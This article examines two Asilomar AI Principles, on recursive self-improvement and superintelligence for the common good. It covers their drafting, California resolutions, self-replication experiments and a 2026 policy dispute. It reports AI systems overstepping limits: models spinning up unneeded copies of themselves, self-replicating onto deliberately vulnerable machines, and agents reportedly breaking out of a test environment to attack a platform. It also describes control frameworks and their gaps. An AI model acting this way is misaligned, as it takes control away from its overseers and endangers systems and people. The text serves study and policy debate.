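# The Asilomar AI Principles on recursive self-improvement and on superintelligence for the common good

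## What the two principles say and how they were adopted

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short guidelines for the development of artificial intelligence (AI). AI researchers, company executives, economists, lawyers and philosophers agreed on them in January 2017 at a conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked on extreme risks from powerful technologies since 2014, organised the conference. Most of the principles cover topics such as privacy, research funding and the transparency of automated decisions. Principle 22 concerns AI that improves or copies itself. By 2026, critics of the AI companies were demanding outright limits on this kind of AI. Principle 23 concerns the purpose for which anyone may build AI far more intelligent than humans.

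### The wording

Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), headed "Recursive Self-Improvement", covers AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" if the process "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity". Such systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The word "must" appears elsewhere only in Principle 13, on liberty and personal data, and Principle 21, on risks. The drafters did not specify who should apply the measures.

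The principles also do not define their terms. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI, and the improved AI then makes further improvements. For example, a model might find a more efficient way of training models, and its successor, trained that way, might find a better method still. A single improvement that leads to no others is not recursive. Self-replication means that an AI system makes working copies of itself that can run and copy themselves in turn. Copying a model's files to a second computer is not self-replication if an engineer does the copying. Improvement raises the quality of AI and replication raises its quantity, which is why the second clause mentions both "quality" and "quantity". Because that clause refers to rapid increases, the principle would not cover a program that could only make itself slightly better, and slowly.

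Under Principle 23, "Common Good", developers should build superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". They should also build it "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a closely similar "common good principle" in 2014. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else is not a superintelligence.

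Principles 14 and 15 sound similar to Principle 23. Under Principle 14, AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible, and under Principle 15, the prosperity it creates should reach everyone. Both apply to all AI, and a developer could satisfy them by building for profit and sharing the proceeds afterwards. Principle 23 instead sets a condition on developing superintelligence at all. A government that set out to build superintelligence for national advantage would breach it, even if it later shared the gains with the rest of the world.

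FLI placed both principles in the last of the document's three groups, "Longer-term Issues", which contains Principles 19 to 23. Principle 19 warns against strong assumptions about how capable AI can become, because experts do not agree. Principle 20 says that advanced AI could change the history of life on Earth and deserves care and resources to match. Principle 21 says that planning for the risks of AI, including existential ones (those that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future), should be "commensurate with their expected impact".

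Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended the conference, told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that much depends on the word "commensurate". If planners multiply the size of a harm by its probability, a vast but almost impossible catastrophe can dominate the calculation. Principle 22 instead requires strict controls on any system within its scope, whatever the estimated danger.

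### The conference and the drafting

The meeting followed a smaller FLI conference in Puerto Rico in 2015. Biologists had also met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on limits for experiments with recombinant DNA. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, predicted in *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (Conn, 2017) that within a decade people would consider the AI conference as important as the 1975 meeting.

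The programme included both self-improvement and superintelligence, according to *Beneficial AI 2017*, where Ariel Conn (2017), one of the local organisers, published it. At a workshop for FLI's grant holders on 4 January, a panel discussed whether recursive self-improvement would lead to a "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff", meaning that machine intelligence would pass the human level quickly, gradually or not at all. The main conference ran from the evening of 5 January to midday on 8 January. The afternoon of 7 January was devoted to superintelligence, with talks by Bostrom, Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind and Jaan Tallinn of FLI. Conn also lists 156 attendees by name and one unidentified person in the group photograph.

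The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers drafted the principles. They first read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology, and condensed it by looking for overlaps. Lin compared the result to a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier studies, and mentioned that Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House had already issued their own principles. Before the meeting, the organisers surveyed the attendees, asked for improvements and additions, and rewrote the list substantially.

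At Asilomar, small breakout groups went through the new list, improving some principles, adding several, and in a number of cases producing competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version of each principle. Each of the 23 principles in the final document had the support of at least 90% of the participants.

In that account, the organisers do not reproduce the rejected versions or say at which stage Principles 22 and 23 were added. *Susan Schneider Interview* (Conn, 2017) may preserve wording from an earlier draft. Its version of Principle 9 gives the designers of AI an "obligation" to shape its moral implications, where the published text has "opportunity". Its version of Principle 23 has an extra "for", which does not change the meaning. Confidentiality helps explain why the record is thin. Yampolskiy recalled that the participants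 met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called most of the proposed principles "generic platitudes", such as the belief that the benefits of AI should go to everybody, which is close to the second half of Principle 23. Over lunch, each table discussed the principles' wording and which ones to support. Some people rolled their eyes and others became emotionally invested; Alexander heard that people at certain tables "did everything short of come to blows". Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University and one of the scientific organisers, remembered the lunches as calmer. Selman told Conn (2017), in *Bart Selman Interview*, that most principles struck the people present as obviously sound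 and that they modified a few. Neither man mentions any argument over Principle 22.

If all 156 people on the list answered the survey, a principle could reach the 90% threshold with as many as fifteen of them withholding support. That is still a high threshold for a group that included, by Alexander's account, many researchers who were publicly sceptical of superintelligence. It was easier to reach because both principles are conditional. Someone who thinks that no machine will ever improve itself rapidly can still agree that, if one did, it should be under strict control.

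Comments from signatories support this. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with Principle 19 but disliked its apparent hint that superhuman AI was close, and told FLI that this worry distracted from nearer problems such as job losses. Yampolskiy also signed, while expecting humans to lose all control over superintelligent systems. The vote is therefore good evidence that the participants could accept a common wording, but not that they agreed about the danger. Similarly, Alexander thought the conference as a whole had convinced everyone that everyone valued safety research, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

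The figure also does not measure opinion among AI researchers at large. FLI chose whom to invite, and critics have objected that the guests did not represent the world whose future they discussed. The organisers reported the threshold but not the result for each principle, so Principle 22 may have barely passed or passed without dissent. The procedure also favoured general language because it dropped any principle that more than a tenth of the room would not support. A proposal for a particular test for self-improving systems, or a particular regulator, would have given people a reason to vote no.

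### Signatures and interviews

FLI then put the principles on its website for anyone to sign. The page is dated 11 August 2017, but the text was public months earlier. Yampolskiy's interview, which includes the reasons for signing, dates from 19 January. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), sent on 2 February, invited readers to join thousands of existing signatories and described the principles as material for discussion and as "aspirational goals".

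The Future of Life Institute's page counts 5,720 signatures. A resolution before the California legislature in 2023 divides the same total into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, so slightly less than a third come from the field. The institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists among the signatories two heads of AI companies, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded xAI. It also lists the researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Jeff Dean and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, attended the conference, but attending did not count as signing. The signatories signed as individuals, and no company committed itself to the principles.

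It is harder to establish what the signatories took Principle 22 to require. FLI published interviews with fifteen researchers about the principles and lists them in *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*. Conn asked each researcher about a selection of the principles, but did not ask Yampolskiy, Selman, Lin or the philosopher Susan Schneider about Principle 22, although Selman had sat on the workshop panel about recursive self-improvement. Lin and Schneider did discuss Principle 23, which was not in the selections for Yampolskiy and Selman. Lin called it perhaps "the most ambitious of all principles" and asked whose ethics would count if people turned out to have no common set. Schneider doubted that anyone yet knew how to specify shared ideals in the design of a machine. FLI's discussion page also links to articles on particular principles, but none of their titles mentions recursive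 self-improvement.

Lin told Conn that principles of any kind are much better than nothing, but that they will not stop a lot of people from doing bad things. He said a society that relied on them as its main defence would be "in for a rough ride".

### Legal standing

Signing the principles is voluntary and creates no legal duty, and no organization exists to check whether signatories comply. The principles have come closest to official status in California, where state legislators twice asked their colleagues to endorse them.

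Assembly member Kevin Kiley led the first attempt, Assembly Concurrent Resolution (ACR) 215. According to the history in Open States' *ACR 215* (2018), the Assembly adopted it on 25 June 2018 and the Senate on 30 August, by 39 votes to none. A concurrent resolution states a shared position of the two houses. It does not go to the governor for signature or become a statute, so Future of Life Institute staff used too strong a word when they announced, the day after the Senate vote, that the state had adopted "legislation" in support of the principles. They conceded in the same announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

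Assembly member Josh Hoover introduced a nearly identical text, ACR 96, in June 2023, a few months after the release of GPT-4 had brought AI to the top of the political agenda. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote an analysis for the hearing. *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) notes that the principles "are not legally binding". It reprints all 23 but does not analyse Principles 22 or 23. It suggests that the principles might help with the more immediate issues of facial recognition, licence-plate readers and automated decision tools.

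The Assembly adopted ACR 96 by 74 votes to none on 14 August 2023. Nine days later the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, where it stayed. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) lists its status as "Failed", but AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024. The AGORA entry is almost certainly a mistake. California's two-year legislative session ended that day, and unfinished measures lapse when the session ends. The history in Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) also shows no Senate vote.

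ACR 96 would have changed little for AI developers even if the Senate had adopted it. In its operative part, the legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values for AI development and public policy. The only instruction is for the Chief Clerk of the Assembly to send copies of the resolution to its author.

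## Principle 22: controls on AI that improves or copies itself

The worry behind Principle 22 is much older than the conference. Alan Turing argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He did not explain in detail how this would happen. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on code-breaking during the Second World War, proposed a mechanism in 1959 and gave its best-known statement in 1965.

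### The argument for an intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by recursive self-improvement. He concluded that this would leave humans far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention they needed to make.

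People often quote the passage without its ending. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, stops at the last invention. The fuller version on the reading site Bookmate adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which is the subject of Principle 22. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*.

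Good's argument assumes, without defending it, that each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. Even if people can build a machine better than any human at AI research, and it then designs a better one, an intelligence explosion follows only if this assumption holds. The main objection is that researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further one may be harder to find and may not come sooner.

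Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) deals with this objection by treating the speed of progress as the skilled effort put into making a system more intelligent, divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which Bostrom calls "recalcitrance". Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, that effort grows with its intelligence. Progress speeds up if recalcitrance grows more slowly than the effort, and slows down if it grows faster. Bostrom thought an intelligence explosion likely enough that people should work out how to control such a system before building it, since they might not get a second attempt.

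An invented example shows how much depends on the ratio. Suppose that each doubling of an AI system's capability also doubles the speed of research, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times the effort of the last, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months and the third takes 6.75. Ten doublings, which make the system about a thousand times as capable, take about 45 months. Further doublings bring the total closer to 48 months without reaching it. No real process could fit endless doublings into four years, so a shortage of chips or the time experiments take would have to stop it at some point.

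If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times the effort of the last, the second takes 15 months and the third 18.75. Progress slows, and ten doublings take about 33 years. If the factor is exactly two, every doubling takes 12 months. The system improves itself recursively in all three cases, but Good's explosion happens only when the factor is below two. The example also favors Good's argument by assuming that twice the capability means twice the research speed. If researchers spend much of their time waiting for computers to finish experiments, a more capable system would speed up research less.

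Copying is simpler than self-improvement because it requires no new discoveries. If the number of systems doubles every day, one system becomes 1,024 after ten days, provided computers are available to run them. No copy is more intelligent than the original.

### The wording, clause by clause

Principle 22 applies to systems "designed to" improve or copy themselves. That plainly includes deliberate projects, such as the work Clune defends in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. It less clearly includes a system built for some other purpose that starts rewriting its own code to do its job better. Nobody designed that system to improve itself, so on a literal reading the principle would not apply, even though an unplanned improvement is arguably more worrying than one a team expected and prepared for.

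Principle 22 is harder to apply to a laboratory in which people and AI improve models together, a situation that existed by 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Writing code is only part of AI research, and the figure does not show who chose the experiments. Still, if each version of Claude helps to build a better one, the laboratory as a whole contains the loop that Good described, even if no single system in it is "designed to" self-improve. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported the company's warning that AI might soon advance without human involvement. Someone who read Principle 22 literally could wait until then to apply it, and the controls might be late. It makes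 more sense to apply the principle to the whole development process, but the drafters did not write it that way.

The next clause, "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity", has the opposite effect. "Could" sets a low threshold because rapid improvement need only be possible. In the invented example, a developer would need to know whether the factor was 1.5 or 2.5 to predict an explosion, and would probably learn this only by going ahead. Until then the developer could not rule out rapid improvement, so the principle would apply. But the principle does not define "rapidly". A thousandfold gain in 45 months would surely count, but a steady doubling every year might not, even though it would reach the same level in ten years.

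Principle 22 lists increases in quality and quantity as alternatives, but making more copies of a system can also lead to a better one. A thousand copies of a system that can do AI research amount to a large research staff and might find improvements that a single copy would take years to reach. A developer who controlled only how a system improves itself, and let it copy itself freely, could therefore see increases in both quality and quantity.

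The words "must be subject to" permit the activity, so someone could sign the principles and go on building self-improving AI under strict controls. This fits Clune's view that humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI and that people who care about safety should therefore work on it.

Principle 22 does not specify what "strict safety and control measures" are, who should judge whether they are strict enough, or what should happen to a developer who goes without them. Principle 8 in the Future of Life Institute's list is more specific about oversight, requiring that "a competent human authority" be able to audit an autonomous system's explanation when the system takes part in a judicial decision. A developer might cut a system off from the internet, limit its computing power, or require a person to approve each new version, and these measures differ greatly in cost and in what they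 would prevent. A control that works on one version of a self-improving system may also fail on a more capable successor. AI companies have since filled some of these gaps for their own models in their safety frameworks.

### The German scientists' critique

The most thorough early criticism came from the Federation of German Scientists (VDW), which grew out of a 1957 protest by eighteen physicists against nuclear armament. Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, agreed with the signatories about the danger and called the principles "an excellent starting point" for discussion. But they objected that the principles were not a suitable basis for setting or enforcing absolute limits.

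Bartosch and colleagues also objected that the principles contain many undefined legal terms. Someone would have to define these before anyone could apply the principles, and they asked who has the right to do so. They made this point about the principles as a whole, but "rapidly" and "strict" are good examples. They also doubted that voluntary agreements among researchers could work when companies want profits and governments want military advantage. A researcher who put the principles before an employer's interests might lose a job or even go to prison.

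Bartosch and colleagues' deeper objection was about timing. They argued that preventing a hazard means acting before the development that leads to it gains irreversible momentum, and that governments already accept this logic, at least on paper, for nuclear weapons and climate change. They thought it applied especially well to AI that improves itself, because people learn more slowly than such a system would. After some unknown point, they argued, nobody could follow what the system was doing or correct it. Rules agreed after that point would be useless, and a sufficiently capable system might override even rules agreed before it. They therefore wanted the European Union's precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious danger is no reason to delay protection, to apply to AI. If nobody knows when strong AI (AI with a general ability to learn and to develop by itself) will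 arrive or what it will do, they argued, states should agree on red lines in advance and enforce them.

They criticised Principle 22 less harshly than the principles around it. They objected that Principle 21 requires only efforts, which can fail, but found the wording of Principle 22 "appropriate to the subject". However, they pointed out that it allows research on strong AI to continue under controls and doesn't mention a ban. They admitted that a ban would also have problems, since someone might ignore it to gain political or religious power.

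Bartosch and colleagues also argued that a precautionary approach would reverse the conference's voting rule. Instead of requiring 90% support to include a principle that restrained AI, as the organisers had, it would require 90% approval before anyone developed or applied the technology. Taken literally, this would let a small minority block almost anything, and the paper does not say who would vote. But the comparison does show that the Asilomar procedure placed the burden of proof on those who wanted restraints. The paper's recommendations were more practical: binding rules that could include prohibitions or moratoria, state and international bodies with powers to impose sanctions, and safety assessments before any product reaches the market.

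The critique is right that Principle 22 could not stop anyone. It is less convincing as an argument for replacing the principle with a ban, partly because the proposed ban would cover strong AI in general, including a system that never altered itself, while Principle 22 covers only systems that improve or copy themselves. A ban would also need the definitions that Bartosch and colleagues found missing.

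A broad text was defensible in 2017 because people who disagreed about the timing of a major change could all sign a conditional statement. The organisers wrote in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter that they expected such a change "over unknown timescales". Yampolskiy told Conn that researchers were far from having settled solutions to most of the issues, but that it was important to show the world that leaders in the field took them seriously.

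Detailed rules might also have become outdated. In 2017 it was natural to picture a single program rewriting its own code, and controls written for that case might not have covered a company whose models write most of its software. A broad principle can cover both, but its drafters have to add the details once they know more, and Principle 22 sets no date for doing so.

### Tests of self-replication

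Researchers can test copying more easily than an intelligence explosion, because they can watch whether a copy starts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses 20 tasks called RepliBench to measure the skills involved. The tasks cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and computing power, starting a copy, and keeping it running. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

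This is a steep rise, but a 60% score does not mean that a model could copy itself in six attempts out of ten, because a real attempt requires completing several steps in a row without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. The models actually did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at starting copies and keeping them running. The tasks were also simpler than the real actions. The institute considered success in the real world unlikely at the time and had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

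Other teams have tested the whole process at once, and their results depend heavily on what they count as replication. Researchers at Fudan University reported that two fairly weak models made running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. A commentary, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, replied that the models had done little more than copy files, run them and check for errors. Raizada (2025), in *SOCK*, also required copies to persist and to work in different computing environments, and found that models still faced significant obstacles.

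Telling a model to copy itself tests whether it can, but not whether it would do so unasked. To study the second question, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, put 21 models in charge of a simulated online service and gave them ordinary goals, such as keeping response times low when demand rose. A model could reach the goal by launching more copies of itself, but the instructions did not mention this. Each model had ten trials per scenario, and the researchers counted how often it made more copies than the task required. More than half of the models showed a pronounced tendency to do so. In the test with rising demand, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct made too many copies in every trial, for a total of 66, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 never made too many and made 20 in total. Both completed the task every time, so a test of ability alone would have missed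 the difference.

The researchers call this "uncontrolled self-replication", which is too strong for much of it. The models were using a cluster of computers that the researchers had given them, and adding capacity was a sensible response to heavy demand. Making too many copies there is wasteful, but still some way from escaping. The study does raise a problem for Principle 22, which covers systems designed to self-replicate, because nobody had designed these models to do so.

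The results from 2026 are more serious. Palisade Research, an American research group, gave models the task of spreading across computers with deliberately planted security flaws. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reports success rates of up to 33% for models copying themselves and 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 installing a different company's model. A narrow reading of Principle 22 would exclude the higher figure, because Claude did not copy itself. The experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026) worried less about AI escaping human control on its own than about criminals using it to automate known hacking techniques.

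Anthropic published the newest tests in October 2026. The largest models need data centres, where their developers can watch them and switch them off, so the company looked at models small enough to run on cheap household devices. In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) describes how researchers planted a self-copying program on a simulated network of eight machines and told it to spread. Among the models with freely downloadable weights, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but could not link them. Based on how fast small models had been improving, Anthropic estimated that one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

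Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, replied that Anthropic had engineered the experiment to succeed. The researchers' own software started the programs, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also mentions that the researchers had removed some security steps. These are good reasons not to treat four successes in five as a forecast for real networks, but the experiment still showed that GLM-5.2 could carry out the whole sequence with security weakened, which the smaller models could not.

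Anthropic expected such a program to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days, but to be hard to eliminate. At three days per doubling, one copy would become 1,024 in 30 days, compared with ten days in the example above. Anyone can download these models and no company controls where they run, so a developer would have to apply the "strict safety and control measures" of Principle 22 before releasing the weights.

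## From control measures to calls for limits: the dispute of 2026

Principle 22 did not specify what "strict safety and control measures" should be. Scientists and AI companies had both tried to do so before the dispute of 2026 began.

### A red line and three company frameworks

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This rule is easier to check than Principle 22, because a developer's records can show whether a person approved a step, while people can disagree about whether a control is "strict". It also covers a system that starts improving itself even if nobody designed it to. But approval can become a formality, because a manager who does not understand a training run that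 AI planned, coded and evaluated can still approve it. The scientists also had no power to enforce their red lines.

AI companies instead published safety frameworks, policies that tie safeguards to stated levels of model capability. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, for example by working as a superhuman research scientist. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. This matters here because a company can use a model to build the next one without ever selling it.

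A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends the safeguards, and the company's management decides on them. The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that self-improvement was the only risk category for which OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 listed no outside evaluators. Outside groups had tested the model's biological and hacking abilities. The critique also criticizes OpenAI for never defining which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level.

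Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, has separate thresholds for models that greatly speed up AI research and models that can automate it. When a model reaches either threshold, the framework calls for tighter security around the model's weights and a review of the safety case, including before large-scale use inside the company. Google's own staff make the judgement.

Anthropic split its threshold in two in March 2025. A model would reach the first by fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the second by dramatically accelerating model improvement. The first required stronger security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The chief executive and a designated officer made the decision.

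Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework also contained a stronger promise. The original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. On 24 February, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) said that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions.

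Anthropic's old promise went further than Principle 22 by specifying what would happen if controls were missing. But Anthropic had made the promise to itself and could withdraw it, which supports the German scientists' doubts about voluntary agreements.

### Anthropic's warning in June

On 4 June, Anthropic warned that AI might be able to design and build its own successors sooner than most institutions were prepared for. It reported what share of its code Claude wrote and published evidence about how well Claude could do the other parts of AI research.

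Claude was strongest at reaching a goal that someone else had set. In one test, a model is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautioned that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result does not mean that real training would become 52 times faster.

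A second experiment gave Claude more freedom. The research problem was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and researchers scored progress as the share of a performance gap that a method closed. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

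Anthropic also tested judgement, which it considered the largest remaining gap. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

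Anthropic thought it would probably be good to slow AI development if this could be done effectively. It expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. Several laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggered the pause, what ended it and who settled disputes. The company promised research on these questions but did not name an enforcer.

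Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that critics doubted the offer. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not consider it a genuine call to slow down and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown. The warning also came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and a dramatic claim about its own models could help attract investors. The timing is a reason to examine the company's figures closely, but Anthropic had also published caveats that weakened its case.

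### Calls to slow the pace

In July, employees of several AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would make it possible to slow down later, but the signatories did not ask for any limit in the meantime.

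That month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on the weekend of 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave the attack as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He wrote that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

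The essay proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its training methods and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

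Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. Reuters, in BNN Bloomberg's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), reported a call for a "pause", but Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take longer to make each model safe while continuing to build new ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because current models, unlike those of 2023, were capable enough for researchers to see what goes wrong.

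Principle 22 is compatible with all of this, because outside evaluators are a control measure and the companies would keep developing the systems the principle covers.

### Governments, campaigners and FLI

Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, at the opening of the UN General Assembly. Its first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. They asked companies for independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

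The leaders therefore wanted controls, but the institution they described could only call a meeting, not stop a company. They did not mention self-improvement. Testing before deployment might also come too late to address self-improvement, because a company can use a model for AI research months before releasing it. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. The next day, President Trump ruled out American support for any "globalist scheme" of AI control, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

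Campaigners responded on 24 September with AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI). They welcomed the leaders' call but asked governments to limit self-improvement "until it can be done safely". They objected that companies set, measure and judge their own limits. They wanted governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent bodies verify, and an authority with enforcement powers to make developers demonstrate safety, including for models used only inside the company. These measures would address both the lack of outside evaluators at OpenAI and the gap in the leaders' proposal. The signatories did not say where the threshold should lie or what would count as safe, so governments would still have to settle the questions that the drafters at Asilomar had left open.

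FLI was one of 22 organisations that had signed by 28 September, but its own demands went further. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, written on the same day as the campaigners' statement, FLI's president, Aguirre (2026), called for a halt to developing the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". Aguirre wanted every country to license AI systems both before development and before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar from its market any company that failed basic safety requirements. National governments could do this without waiting for a treaty.

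Four days later, FLI's policy director responded to the heads of state with a softer proposal than Aguirre's, which had given no condition for lifting the halt. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) asked countries to press companies to immediately limit self-improvement until researchers had found out how to make it safe. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had already made that request. Brakel also wanted governments to invest in technology for verifying how AI chips are used, which a future agreement between the United States and China would need.

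Both demands go beyond Principle 22. FLI had already moved towards limits in 2023, when it asked laboratories in an open letter to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. That pause covered large models in general, but by 2026 FLI wanted governments to restrict the specific activity that its 2017 principles had asked developers to control. This brought it closer to the German scientists, who had criticised the principles for not mentioning a ban. FLI was now speaking only for itself, so the change does not show that the participants at Asilomar had changed their minds.

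Governments continued to prefer controls. On 9 November, the French president's office published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in which policymakers, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. It would include shared technical standards and build on existing frameworks.

### The November statement and the case against stopping alone

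On 18 November, the dispute turned to Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes a statement whose signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, a co-founder of xAI and a co-founder of Hugging Face. They wanted to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject what they called its reckless bid for technological dominance. The statement called for public opposition but did not propose a particular limit or enforcer. Aguirre, who signed it with FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, also demanded that Anthropic immediately stop its drive for self-improvement and push for a law requiring its competitors to do the same.

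Tegmark accused Anthropic of wearing "two faces" by warning the public about extinction while telling investors that self-improvement was a competitive advantage. Future of Life Institute staff pointed to the company's filing for its share sale, in which Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. They also noted that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause in February, which by their account was nine months before the company expected to need it.

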